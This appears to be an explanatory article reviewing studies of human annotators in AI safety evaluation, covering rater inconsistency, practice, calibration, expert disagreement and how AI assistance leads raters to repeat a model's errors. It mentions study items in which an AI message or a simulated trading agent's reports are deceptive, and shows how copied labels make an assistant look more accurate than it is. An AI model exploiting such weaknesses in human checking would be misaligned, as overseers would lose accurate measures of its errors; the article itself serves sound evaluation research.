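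In PluriHarms, a second dataset that bears more directly on safety, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical version of much the same request. That person may have thought the technical version harmless because they did not understand it, in which case the problem was missing knowledge rather than an unstable opinion.

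In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their inconsistency was apparently not just noise that would cancel out across many raters. In small groups of raters, leaving out the inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and raised average ratings. A team that treats all its raters alike may therefore underestimate harm.

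Part of this link between high ratings and consistency could come from the scale itself. A person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 would be consistent even without paying attention. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour severe ones, and the labels would become stricter without becoming more accurate.

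## Do practice, training and expertise help annotators keep up?

Evaluation teams can reduce noisy or mistaken labels by giving annotators more practice, correcting their mistakes, having them talk through disagreements, or recruiting experts. But several of the studies below measure only whether annotators agree, and only one tests the same people on outputs from successive models. Annotators who have become good at judging one model's outputs may be less skilled at judging the next model's.

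### Practice on the same outputs

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters could search the web. The reference label was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking. The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, and returned to the same pool several times.

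| Wave | Task | Accuracy of individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 sentences, without help | 75.1% |
| Second | 611 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about; ten separate groups, nine with AI help | 67.3% without help, on the hardest 280 |
| Follow-up to the second | The same 611, with one kind of AI help | 75.1% on the hardest 280 |
| Third | All 1,918 sentences; four groups, three with AI help | 82.7% without help; 74.1% on the hardest 280 |

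Between the first and third waves, unassisted raters' accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points, so they made about 30% fewer mistakes. They were still less accurate than the AI fact-checker, which judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. The third wave was open to everyone who had taken part before, and some raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the researchers do not report how any individual's accuracy changed, so other explanations are possible.

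Having seen some of the sentences before can explain at most a small part of the raters' gain. A rater who did an average amount of work in every earlier wave, and in all the other groups of the third wave, would have seen about 180 of the 1,918 sentences. Even if that person got every repeated sentence right, overall accuracy would rise by only about 2.4 points.

Self-selection is harder to rule out, because the people who came back may have been the better raters. Suppose half of the first raters were 67.5% accurate and the other half 82.7%, for an average of 75.1%. If only the better half returned, accuracy would rise to 82.7% even if no one had learned anything. Self-selection would explain the whole gain only if all the weaker raters left, but it could explain part of the gain if some of them did.

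The raters also seem to have worked more slowly. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third. The later figure includes the groups with AI help, which slows people down, but the unassisted raters may have taken more time too. Extra motivation probably doesn't explain much. Alongside the second wave, the researchers offered another unassisted group a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Accuracy on the hardest sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

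Some of what people learned may have been how to use the form. Raters could answer "can't confidently assess", which always counted as a mistake, or say that a sentence contained no factual claim, which counted as calling it inaccurate. Someone who stopped choosing these options would score higher without getting better at spotting falsehoods. Jain and colleagues report overall accuracy but not the missed-error rate, so it is unclear how many more false sentences the practised raters caught.

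It is also unclear how much practice improved the final labels. The majority vote in the third wave was 85.8% accurate. For the first wave, the paper's main text gives 80.6% and an appendix gives 84.7%. If the appendix is right, practice mainly removed individual errors that voting would have corrected anyway. However, the third wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which may have lowered the accuracy of its majority vote.

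Learning still seems likely to explain part of the improvement, which is large enough to matter to any evaluation team. But the raters checked the same sentences in every wave, all from one early chatbot's answers. Getting better at that is easier than keeping up with a series of new chatbots.

### Practice changed which AI help was useful

The second wave tested whether AI help made raters more accurate. The AI fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of properly formatted attempts that reached the most common verdict.

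The researchers focused on the 280 sentences for which this confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker, which was meant to help people, was right about only 60.5% of these sentences, so even unpractised people judged them more accurately than it did.

One group worked without help. A second saw only the search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six more groups saw different combinations of the system's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two outputs, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was not. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody belonged to more than one.

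| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(A figure caption in the paper puts the accuracy of unassisted raters at 69.3%, but the breakdown in the last two columns fits 67.3%. The 45% is not in the paper, but follows from the other two figures in its row.)

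Raters who saw the AI's verdicts with its reasoning became much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The drop in accuracy is an example of over-reliance, where people accept an assistant's wrong answer when they would have done better alone. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce the over-reliance.

Showing raters the AI's evidence without its verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This makes sense because an AI can find useful sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who see only the sources can use them but have to reach their own conclusion. The overall gain is uncertain because its p-value was 0.023, which is weak evidence given that the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unassisted group.

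In the third wave, the help no longer improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Evidence made no significant difference, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably become better at finding evidence themselves, so the quotations added little, but the researchers did not test this.

A simple model shows why verdicts could become harmful even if the assistant and people's use of it stayed the same. Suppose a rater adopts the AI's verdict on a share *d* of the sentences, whether or not it is right, and judges the rest alone with accuracy *h*:

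accuracy = (1 − d) × h + d × 0.605

Each adopted verdict lowers the rater's accuracy, on average, by the difference between *h* and 0.605. That difference was 6.8 points before practice and 13.6 points afterwards, so deferring equally often lowered accuracy twice as much after practice. A drop from 74.1% to 70.0% corresponds to adopting the verdict on about 30% of the sentences. Before practice, deferring that often would have lowered accuracy by only 2 points, which the useful evidence in the output could have offset.

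Practice also makes the study's main result harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues combined people and AI by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. This method was 89.3% accurate with the unassisted raters of the first wave and 91.3% with the evidence-assisted raters of the follow-up, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the follow-up was open to people from earlier waves, so its raters had more practice as well as more help. By the third wave, the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted raters, despite fewer ratings per sentence. Some of the 2-point gain credited to the evidence may therefore have come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge.

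### Learning with and without feedback

Jain and colleagues don't describe any feedback on individual ratings after an opening tutorial and quiz, yet people apparently improved. This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that annotators learn slowly because nobody tells them when they are wrong.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. A random half learned the right answer after each pair, while the others saw their results only at the end. Participants who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others.

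Only the group with feedback improved during the session. The fitted trend implies that their accuracy rose from a little over 50% on the first pairs to about 75% on the last, after fewer than 20 pairs. People without feedback were least accurate when they felt most certain. They started with wrong ideas about AI writing, such as that it would be stiff and hard to read, and had no reason to give them up. A few were wrong so consistently that they had presumably found a real difference between the texts but linked it to the wrong source.

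The two studies may differ because only one task let people check their answers. A fact-checker who doubts a sentence and then finds a reliable source learns whether the doubt was justified, but someone judging whether a person or a machine wrote a paragraph cannot look up the answer. If this explanation is right, practice alone should help with safety labels that annotators can verify, such as whether a dosage is correct, and help much less with labels that rest on an impression.

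Feedback also has to be specific enough to learn from. The quick lessons that Clark and colleagues tried and the labelled traces that Chan, Yong and Bach provided helped little or not at all. Milička and colleagues instead had people commit to an answer and then corrected them immediately, which may be why so few examples were enough.

### Calibration can raise agreement without raising accuracy

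For many safety questions, nobody has the right answers to give annotators as feedback, so teams often hold calibration rounds, in which annotators label the same items independently and then discuss their disagreements.

Before Myanmar's 2020 election, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues recruited eight native Burmese speakers who followed the country's politics and trained them for 90 minutes (*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, 2022). The annotators then worked in pairs for four days. Each day, both members of a pair labelled the same 100 Facebook posts as hate speech or not, then discussed their differences on a call with a facilitator. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% on the first day to 93% on the fourth.

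Most of this rise would have happened even if the annotators had labelled posts at random, because they began using the "hate speech" label much less. They gave 286 "hate speech" labels out of 800 in the first round, 48 in the second and 43 in the fourth.

| Round | Share labelled hate speech | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 68.75% | 59% | 0.24 |
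| Fourth | 5% | 93% | 90% | 0.31 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published counts for each annotator, show that agreement beyond chance was low at the start and only slightly higher at the end. Nkemelu and colleagues avoided kappa because one label was so rare, but percentage agreement can't show that the pairs had learned to pick out the same hateful posts. In one fourth-round pair, one annotator flagged two posts and the other none.

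The discussions did bring one pair's thresholds for calling a post hateful closer together. In the first round, one member of the pair called 59 of 100 posts hateful and the other called 13 hateful. By the fourth round, they flagged four and six.

The annotators' shift did not necessarily make their labels more accurate. The researchers had shuffled the posts, so the true share of hate speech should have been similar in every round, and nearly all of the drop must have come from the annotators. They may have learned to apply the guideline, which excludes insults aimed at the army or at government policy, but they may also have become too cautious and started to miss veiled attacks. The facilitator joined the calls partly to stop a pair from being consistently wrong, but nobody compared the labels with an independent reference. Two people who settle a disagreement by adopting one person's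 rule will agree more afterwards, even if the rule is a bad one.

### When a new annotator joins

Only the annotators who took part in calibration share it, so a team can lose it when one of them leaves. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, had three annotators decide whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness. All the annotators were psychology professors or doctoral students who specialised in stigma. In the second round of labelling, all three gave the same label to 62% of texts. Before the third round, a doctoral student replaced one of the professors, and the figure fell to 39%.

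The researchers had just added an explicit decision rule to the guideline to make labels more consistent. Someone who saw only the overall figures might have concluded that the rule had made labels less consistent or that the new texts were harder.

| Pair | Agreement in round two | Agreement in round three |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators who stayed | 68% | 69% |
| First of these with the third annotator | 70% | 54% |
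| Second of these with the third annotator | 85% | 55% |

The two annotators who stayed agreed with each other as much as before, so the newcomer accounts for the fall in agreement. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of texts, compared with 30% and 25% for the other two. These totals imply that the newcomer flagged most of what either colleague flagged, plus more than 60 other texts out of 150. The newcomer had a lower threshold for flagging stigma, which does not suggest that they were bad at recognising it.

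It also doesn't prove that the newcomer was wrong. The team settled disagreements by discussion, and 19% of texts in the finished dataset are labelled stigmatising, which favours the stricter standard of the two annotators who stayed. But those two annotators were the majority in the discussions and had worked with the guideline for longer. A newcomer may sometimes notice things that the group has learned to overlook.

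Annotator turnover seriously complicates comparisons between successive models. Annotators often work on temporary contracts, so different people may label the old and new models' outputs. If the new group flags twice as many outputs, the measured unsafe rate doubles even if the models behave identically. Before attributing a change to a new model, a team should compare annotators pair by pair, as Baes and colleagues did, and have newcomers label some of the old outputs.

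### Experts who do not agree

Recruiting experts helps most when the main problem is a lack of knowledge, as it was in machine translation. Mental health is a harder case because psychiatrists may still disagree about what a good reply is, even though they know much more than crowd workers about how a reply might affect someone in a crisis.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had written 90 replies each. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each reply, and scored the replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood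 of harm, correctness, empathy, and clarity about the chatbot's limits.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which suits numerical ratings better than kappa does:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining noise)

An ICC of 1 means scores differ only because the replies differ. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for clarity about limits to 0.295 for active listening. For all factors together it was 0.27, so about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between replies.

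The ICC may be low partly because the replies were similar in quality. If all 360 had been equally good, its numerator would be close to zero, and the ICC would be low even if the psychiatrists nearly agreed. Kappa can also be low despite near agreement when unsafe outputs are rare. In absolute terms, most of the disagreement was modest. The three ratings typically lay about half a point from their average, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 would produce an average distance of 0.44.

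The psychiatrists appear to have disagreed most about suicide, self-harm and psychosis, the topics on which an evaluation team would most want to rely on experts. The average distance was 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the pattern when they emphasise that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest, on suicide and self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ADHD was the lowest of ten categories, and comparing against an extreme makes a significant gap easier to find.

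Interviews suggest that much of the disagreement came from deliberate differences in standards. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 for clarity about limits, because this psychiatrist reserved high scores for replies that told the user they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and did not pose as therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases.

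The researchers conclude that more calibration would not help, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic for this factor. The psychiatrists would presumably agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI if the form included that question, because it is a plain fact. They would still disagree about how much it matters, but a team could then decide that openly instead of just averaging their ratings.

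More experts would make the average more stable. For *k* raters who vary as these three did, the reliability of their average score is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With the overall ICC of 0.27, averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists gives a reliability of 0.53, and averaging nine would pass 0.75, which counts as excellent. For clarity about limits, passing 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists. But a stable average of ratings based on incompatible standards is still not a correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness.

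The study can't show whether psychiatrists judge replies better than other people do, or whether they are falling behind, because it had only three raters, no comparison group of non-experts and no reference labels. It does show that using experts doesn't guarantee consistent safety labels, even after a calibration session longer than many projects could provide.

### Does skill carry over to the next model?

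Annotators keep up only if what they have learned still works on new outputs. The experiment in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* comes closest to testing this, because the same five people judged articles by several models in turn. The researchers found the first by chance, when one of their initial annotators, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly. They then recruited four others with a similar background, and all four did well too.

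These five annotators recognised 93% of GPT-4o's articles and mislabelled about 4% of human-written ones as AI. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing recognised 57% and mislabelled 52%, which is close to chance. They felt almost as confident as the first group.

After that first batch, the five experienced annotators judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then GPT-4o articles that had gone through an extra round of paraphrasing. OpenAI released o1 during the study, so the researchers added a batch by o1-pro, a model none of the annotators had seen. For the last batch, they gave o1-pro a list of the annotators' clues and told it to avoid them. Each batch had 30 AI articles and 30 human ones.

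| AI articles recognised | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Annotator 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Annotator 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Annotator 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Annotator 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

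Most of the skill carried over, even to a new kind of model and without retraining, which weakens the view that people need a long time to adjust to each release. But Annotator 3, who had recognised nearly all the earlier AI articles, recognised only 5 of 30 by o1-pro. This annotator took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Annotator 2 had similar trouble with Claude, because this annotator relied heavily on words that AI models overuse but did not know which ones Claude overused. Annotator 2 mistook 30% of the human-written articles in that batch for AI.

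The majority vote hid both problems. A team that tracked only the final labels would have seen a drop of one article in 30, even though one of its five annotators had become almost useless. If two others had used the same clue as Annotator 3, the vote would have failed. The group was protected because its annotators mostly looked for different things, and calibration could remove that protection by teaching everyone the same clues.

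The annotators whose skill held up best on o1-pro paid attention to features that may be harder for a model to change. Annotator 4 looked at whether an article had specific details and a reason to exist, and Annotator 5 looked at whether quotations sounded like real speech. This is only a hint because there were just five annotators, but it fits the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, where programmers' habit of running a few simple tests stopped working once the model had learned to pass them. Training people to check claims against sources may stay useful longer than training them to recognize typical errors.

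The psychiatrists disagreed more about empathy when rating Grok-4's replies than when rating the other models' (an average distance of 0.68 against 0.50), and they disagreed most about clarity on limits when rating GPT-5's. As Jafari and colleagues point out, a reliability figure from one model's outputs may not apply to another's. A team that reports its annotators' agreement from a calibration session on last year's model could therefore be wrong about how well they agree now.

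None of these experiments trained people on one model and then compared them with untrained people on a newer one. Jain and colleagues kept the outputs fixed, Milička and colleagues used a single model, and the frequent ChatGPT users had trained themselves. The comparison would be simple to run. Suppose training on the old model's outputs raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on those outputs, but only from 55% to 60% on the new model's. The benefit of training would have fallen from 20 points to 5, and the team should plan to retrain its annotators for each release.

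## Does help from AI keep annotators accurate?

Retraining annotators for each release takes time, and even well-trained annotators need longer to read longer outputs. Evaluation teams can instead have an AI assistant suggest labels, point out possible errors, or split the review of a long output into smaller questions. This help can make annotators more accurate overall but worse at spotting the assistant's own mistakes.

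### What people can add to a model's judgement

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific, covering 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another kind.

About 31% of the questions asked whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an agent was behaving suspiciously. The rest covered facts, including cultural ones, reasoning puzzles, which of two chatbot replies users preferred, and cases where the law or medicine justifies treating groups of people differently.

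The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. But the raters and the model often got different questions wrong.

| Share of all questions | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because on those questions a person's answer would correct the model's error. They call the 15.5% the risk, because there a person's answer would replace a correct one. If someone could always choose the right source, their accuracy would be

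65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Nobody can do this without already knowing the answers, but the figure shows how much people's judgement could add. A second model would add less. On the questions set aside for testing, the best possible combination of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 74.9%, compared with 78.1–79.1% for the best possible combination of either model with people.

Some of the opportunity seems to come from people and Sonnet having different thresholds for objecting, rather than different knowledge. Among robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted. On reports by a simulated trading agent that had received insider tips, people were more lenient than Sonnet. They correctly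 cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet flagged, but missed four deceptive ones that it caught.

### Help that makes people repeat the model's errors

In the first kind of assistance, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers and complete the remaining subtasks. They then reviewed a combined answer.

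| Kind of help | Questions | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because two large changes nearly cancelled out. With candidate answers, raters became 16.1 points less accurate on the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points. They became 7.3 points more accurate on the questions that Sonnet got right, which raised overall accuracy by 4.8 points.

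With the subtasks, the raters' accuracy rose by two points, but the opportunity for them to improve on Gemini's answers fell from 13.2% of questions to about 8%. The accuracy of the best possible combination of raters and Gemini therefore fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%.

The robot tasks come closest to ordinary safety labelling. Raters correctly refused 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. With help, they also correctly accepted more safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more permissive.

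Offering alternatives did little to protect raters from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on deception questions and 16% of the time on reply preferences. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so random choices would have been right about half the time.

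Raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, but the wording of its reasons could reveal its preference. In one conversation, an AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The reference label was "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet stated plainly that the denial was truthful, but introduced the case for deception with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who read these reasons called the message honest.

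On some datasets, the subtasks left raters little to do. Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks for the cultural questions. For one question about reply preferences, it filled in several sub-answers that all favoured the same reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, which was wrong according to the reference label. They took 57 to 347 seconds, while the unassisted raters took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose correctly. Longer working time is therefore weak evidence that an annotator has checked the assistant's reasoning.

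Help was most useful where the model was much more accurate than the raters. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on the questions about treating groups differently. On that dataset's test set, Sonnet was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.9% for unassisted people. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that call for a web search. The assistant could not search the web, so it often gave answers from memory to people who may have been able to look them up.

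### How firm is this result?

Shi and colleagues do not show that they assigned people to the three conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. This matters most for the robot tasks, where only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements. If those 11 were unusually careful, that would explain part of the rise in the missed-error rate.

One unusual dataset probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on the model's errors. When the researchers weighted all eight datasets equally, individual raters were 12.6 points less accurate on Sonnet's errors with candidate answers, and 10.8 points less accurate on Gemini's with subtasks. The confidence intervals exclude zero, but they cover only the uncertainty from which questions were sampled, not from which people were in each group.

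Each model supplied only one kind of help, so the study can't show whether candidate answers help less than subtasks or Sonnet is a worse assistant than Gemini. The researchers also defined "model wrong" by the model's answers in a separate test, not by the advice raters saw. The advice could differ from those answers, particularly on the two factual datasets, where the models had web search in the test but not when assisting. The results therefore show that raters' errors came to overlap more with the model's, but not how often raters followed bad advice.

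Faulty reference labels could explain part of the fall. The researchers required the labels in each dataset to be at least 90% accurate. If 10% were wrong and Sonnet was right in all those cases, 29% of its supposed errors would be correct answers. Raters who moved towards Sonnet's answers on those questions would have improved, though the study would count them as getting worse. But mislabelling could explain the whole 16-point fall only if the help had changed the raters' majority answer on more than half of the mislabelled questions and made no difference on Sonnet's real errors.

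The choice of difficult questions also affects the results. The researchers excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. On ordinary outputs, an assistant might be right 95% of the time. If candidate answers changed raters' accuracy by the same amounts as in the study, the overall effect would be

0.95 × 7.3 − 0.05 × 16.1 ≈ +6.1 points

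The help would look like a clear success, even though annotators would still catch far fewer of the assistant's mistakes. An evaluation team can see this only by scoring annotators separately on items the assistant gets wrong.

### Choosing between the person and the model

A team could collect a person's answer and a model's answer separately, then use whichever seems more reliable. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

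The main difficulty is that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Given one question that Sonnet got right and one that it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among the three raters.

Safety questions were especially hard to assign. Two selection methods both missed about 59% of the useful human corrections on the robot, deception and suspicious-agent questions, but only 3–4% on the other five datasets. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. The method treated this as high confidence and so passed over 39 correct human answers. Sending people only the items where a model's confidence is low will not catch mistakes like these.

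This approach worked better in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, but that study covered a single task. Shi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving raters evidence without a verdict or asking for their own judgement before showing any advice. Evidence without a verdict helped unpractised raters in the Jain study. Recording the first judgement would at least preserve an independent label and show how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one.

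### Critics that point out errors

An AI critic lists possible errors for the annotator to check. This could make better use of annotators' time, because checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching a long output for errors. The best-known early test is *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues (2024), who built CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. According to Shi and colleagues, people did better with the critic's help than without it, but people and the critic together did no better than the critic alone.

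Both the critic and the code came from models much weaker than those of late 2026. More recent studies of related kinds of help have had mostly discouraging results. Sonnet's reasons for each candidate answer worked somewhat like short critiques, but raters seldom used them to find the right alternative. The debates that Jain and colleagues tested did not help either. Shi and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such debates help mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks. That may be the case when the judge is evaluating an agent that has read a large body of code, but it is less likely for a chatbot reply that the annotator can read in full.

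Critics can also narrow what annotators look for. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI critiques, three language models examined records of agents' work step by step and flagged apparent errors. Annotators then judged whether each flag was in the right place and whether its critique was sound. They reviewed only records with at least one flag, because checking the others would have meant doing the whole evaluation themselves. This is a sensible way to measure how often the critics' flags are correct, but it cannot measure how many errors the critics miss.

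A safety team that used the same shortcut would miss every error its critics missed. Suppose a critic points out 80% of errors and the annotator confirms 90% of those. Together they catch 72%. If the annotator also searches for errors the critic did not flag and finds 60% of them, the total rises to 84%. An annotator who could find 75% of errors alone would therefore do worse by only checking the critic's list, but better by also searching beyond it. A team could find out which of these annotators do in practice by planting errors that the critic is known to miss.

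### Labels suggested in advance

The simplest form of help is to show annotators a model's label and ask them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community support in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, five people marked which of 20 themes appeared, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

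One group saw no suggestions. The others saw themes suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text labeled as AI suggestions, or as highlighted options on the form. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions for all three formats, and the researchers repeated the plain-text version with Llama 3.1.

Without suggestions, the annotators' majority vote included only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it included 81–87%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The five annotators unanimously accepted 38% of GPT-4's choices when these were already highlighted, compared with 8% when they could not see them.

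Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence but did not work faster. In the New York experiments, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though some of the extra time went on answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unassisted group, so they were apparently still reading.

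The suggestions made the models appear much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority label from annotators, using F1, the measure from the study of reasoning traces. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, though neither model's own labels had changed.

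The suggestions also changed what a reader might conclude about the speakers from the labels. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19. A count of unsafe outputs could shift in the same way if the assistant applied a broader or narrower definition of harm than the annotators did.

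The study had no independent reference, so it cannot show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. People scanning a list of 20 themes may have overlooked some that GPT-4 identified. The two models' labels matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched those of unassisted people. Both models may have found themes that people missed, or both may have misapplied the themes in the same way. The annotators were also crowd workers doing a subjective task, and specialists with a clear safety guideline might be better at resisting bad suggestions.

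### Why copied labels look reliable

The earlier model of a rater who adopts the AI's verdict on a share *d* of items also shows how labels can become more consistent as they become less useful for checking the assistant. If the assistant is right with probability *m*, an annotator working alone is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent, then

assistant's score against the annotator = d + (1 − d)[mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

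The first term is *d* because a copied label always matches the assistant's. The table shows what happens when the assistant is 80% accurate and annotators are 85% accurate on their own.

| Labels copied from the assistant | Annotator's accuracy | Agreement between two annotators | Assistant's score | Assistant's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 75% | 71% | 85% |
| Half | 83% | 79% | 86% | 43% |
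| Four fifths | 81% | 90% | 94% | 17% |

When annotators copy four fifths of the labels from the assistant, their accuracy falls by only four points and their agreement rises by 15 points. But they correct only about a sixth of the assistant's errors, and an assistant that is 80% accurate scores 94% against their labels. Without copying, it scores 71%, which is too low because the annotators' own mistakes count against it.

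If the assistant were more accurate than the annotators, copying its answers would improve the labels, but the annotators would still correct fewer of its errors. Whether the help is worthwhile therefore depends on what the labels are for. A team that wants the most accurate labels it can afford may accept a good deal of copying. But to check the assistant, or an LLM judge that makes similar mistakes, a team needs labels from people who have not seen the assistant's answers.

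### Annotators who use chatbots without saying so

Even if a team offers no AI help, its annotators may use a chatbot on their own. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowd workers were using language models to write text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using language models for open-ended questions.

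Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that less experienced researchers overlook some cases. But people who had encountered the problem may have been more likely to answer the survey.

These figures do not measure how often people use AI to choose a label. Clicking "safe" or "unsafe" on a short output is quicker than consulting a chatbot, but with a 3,000-word answer or a long record of an agent's actions, asking a chatbot could save most of the reading. The temptation to ask one should therefore grow as outputs get longer, especially if pay per task stays fixed.

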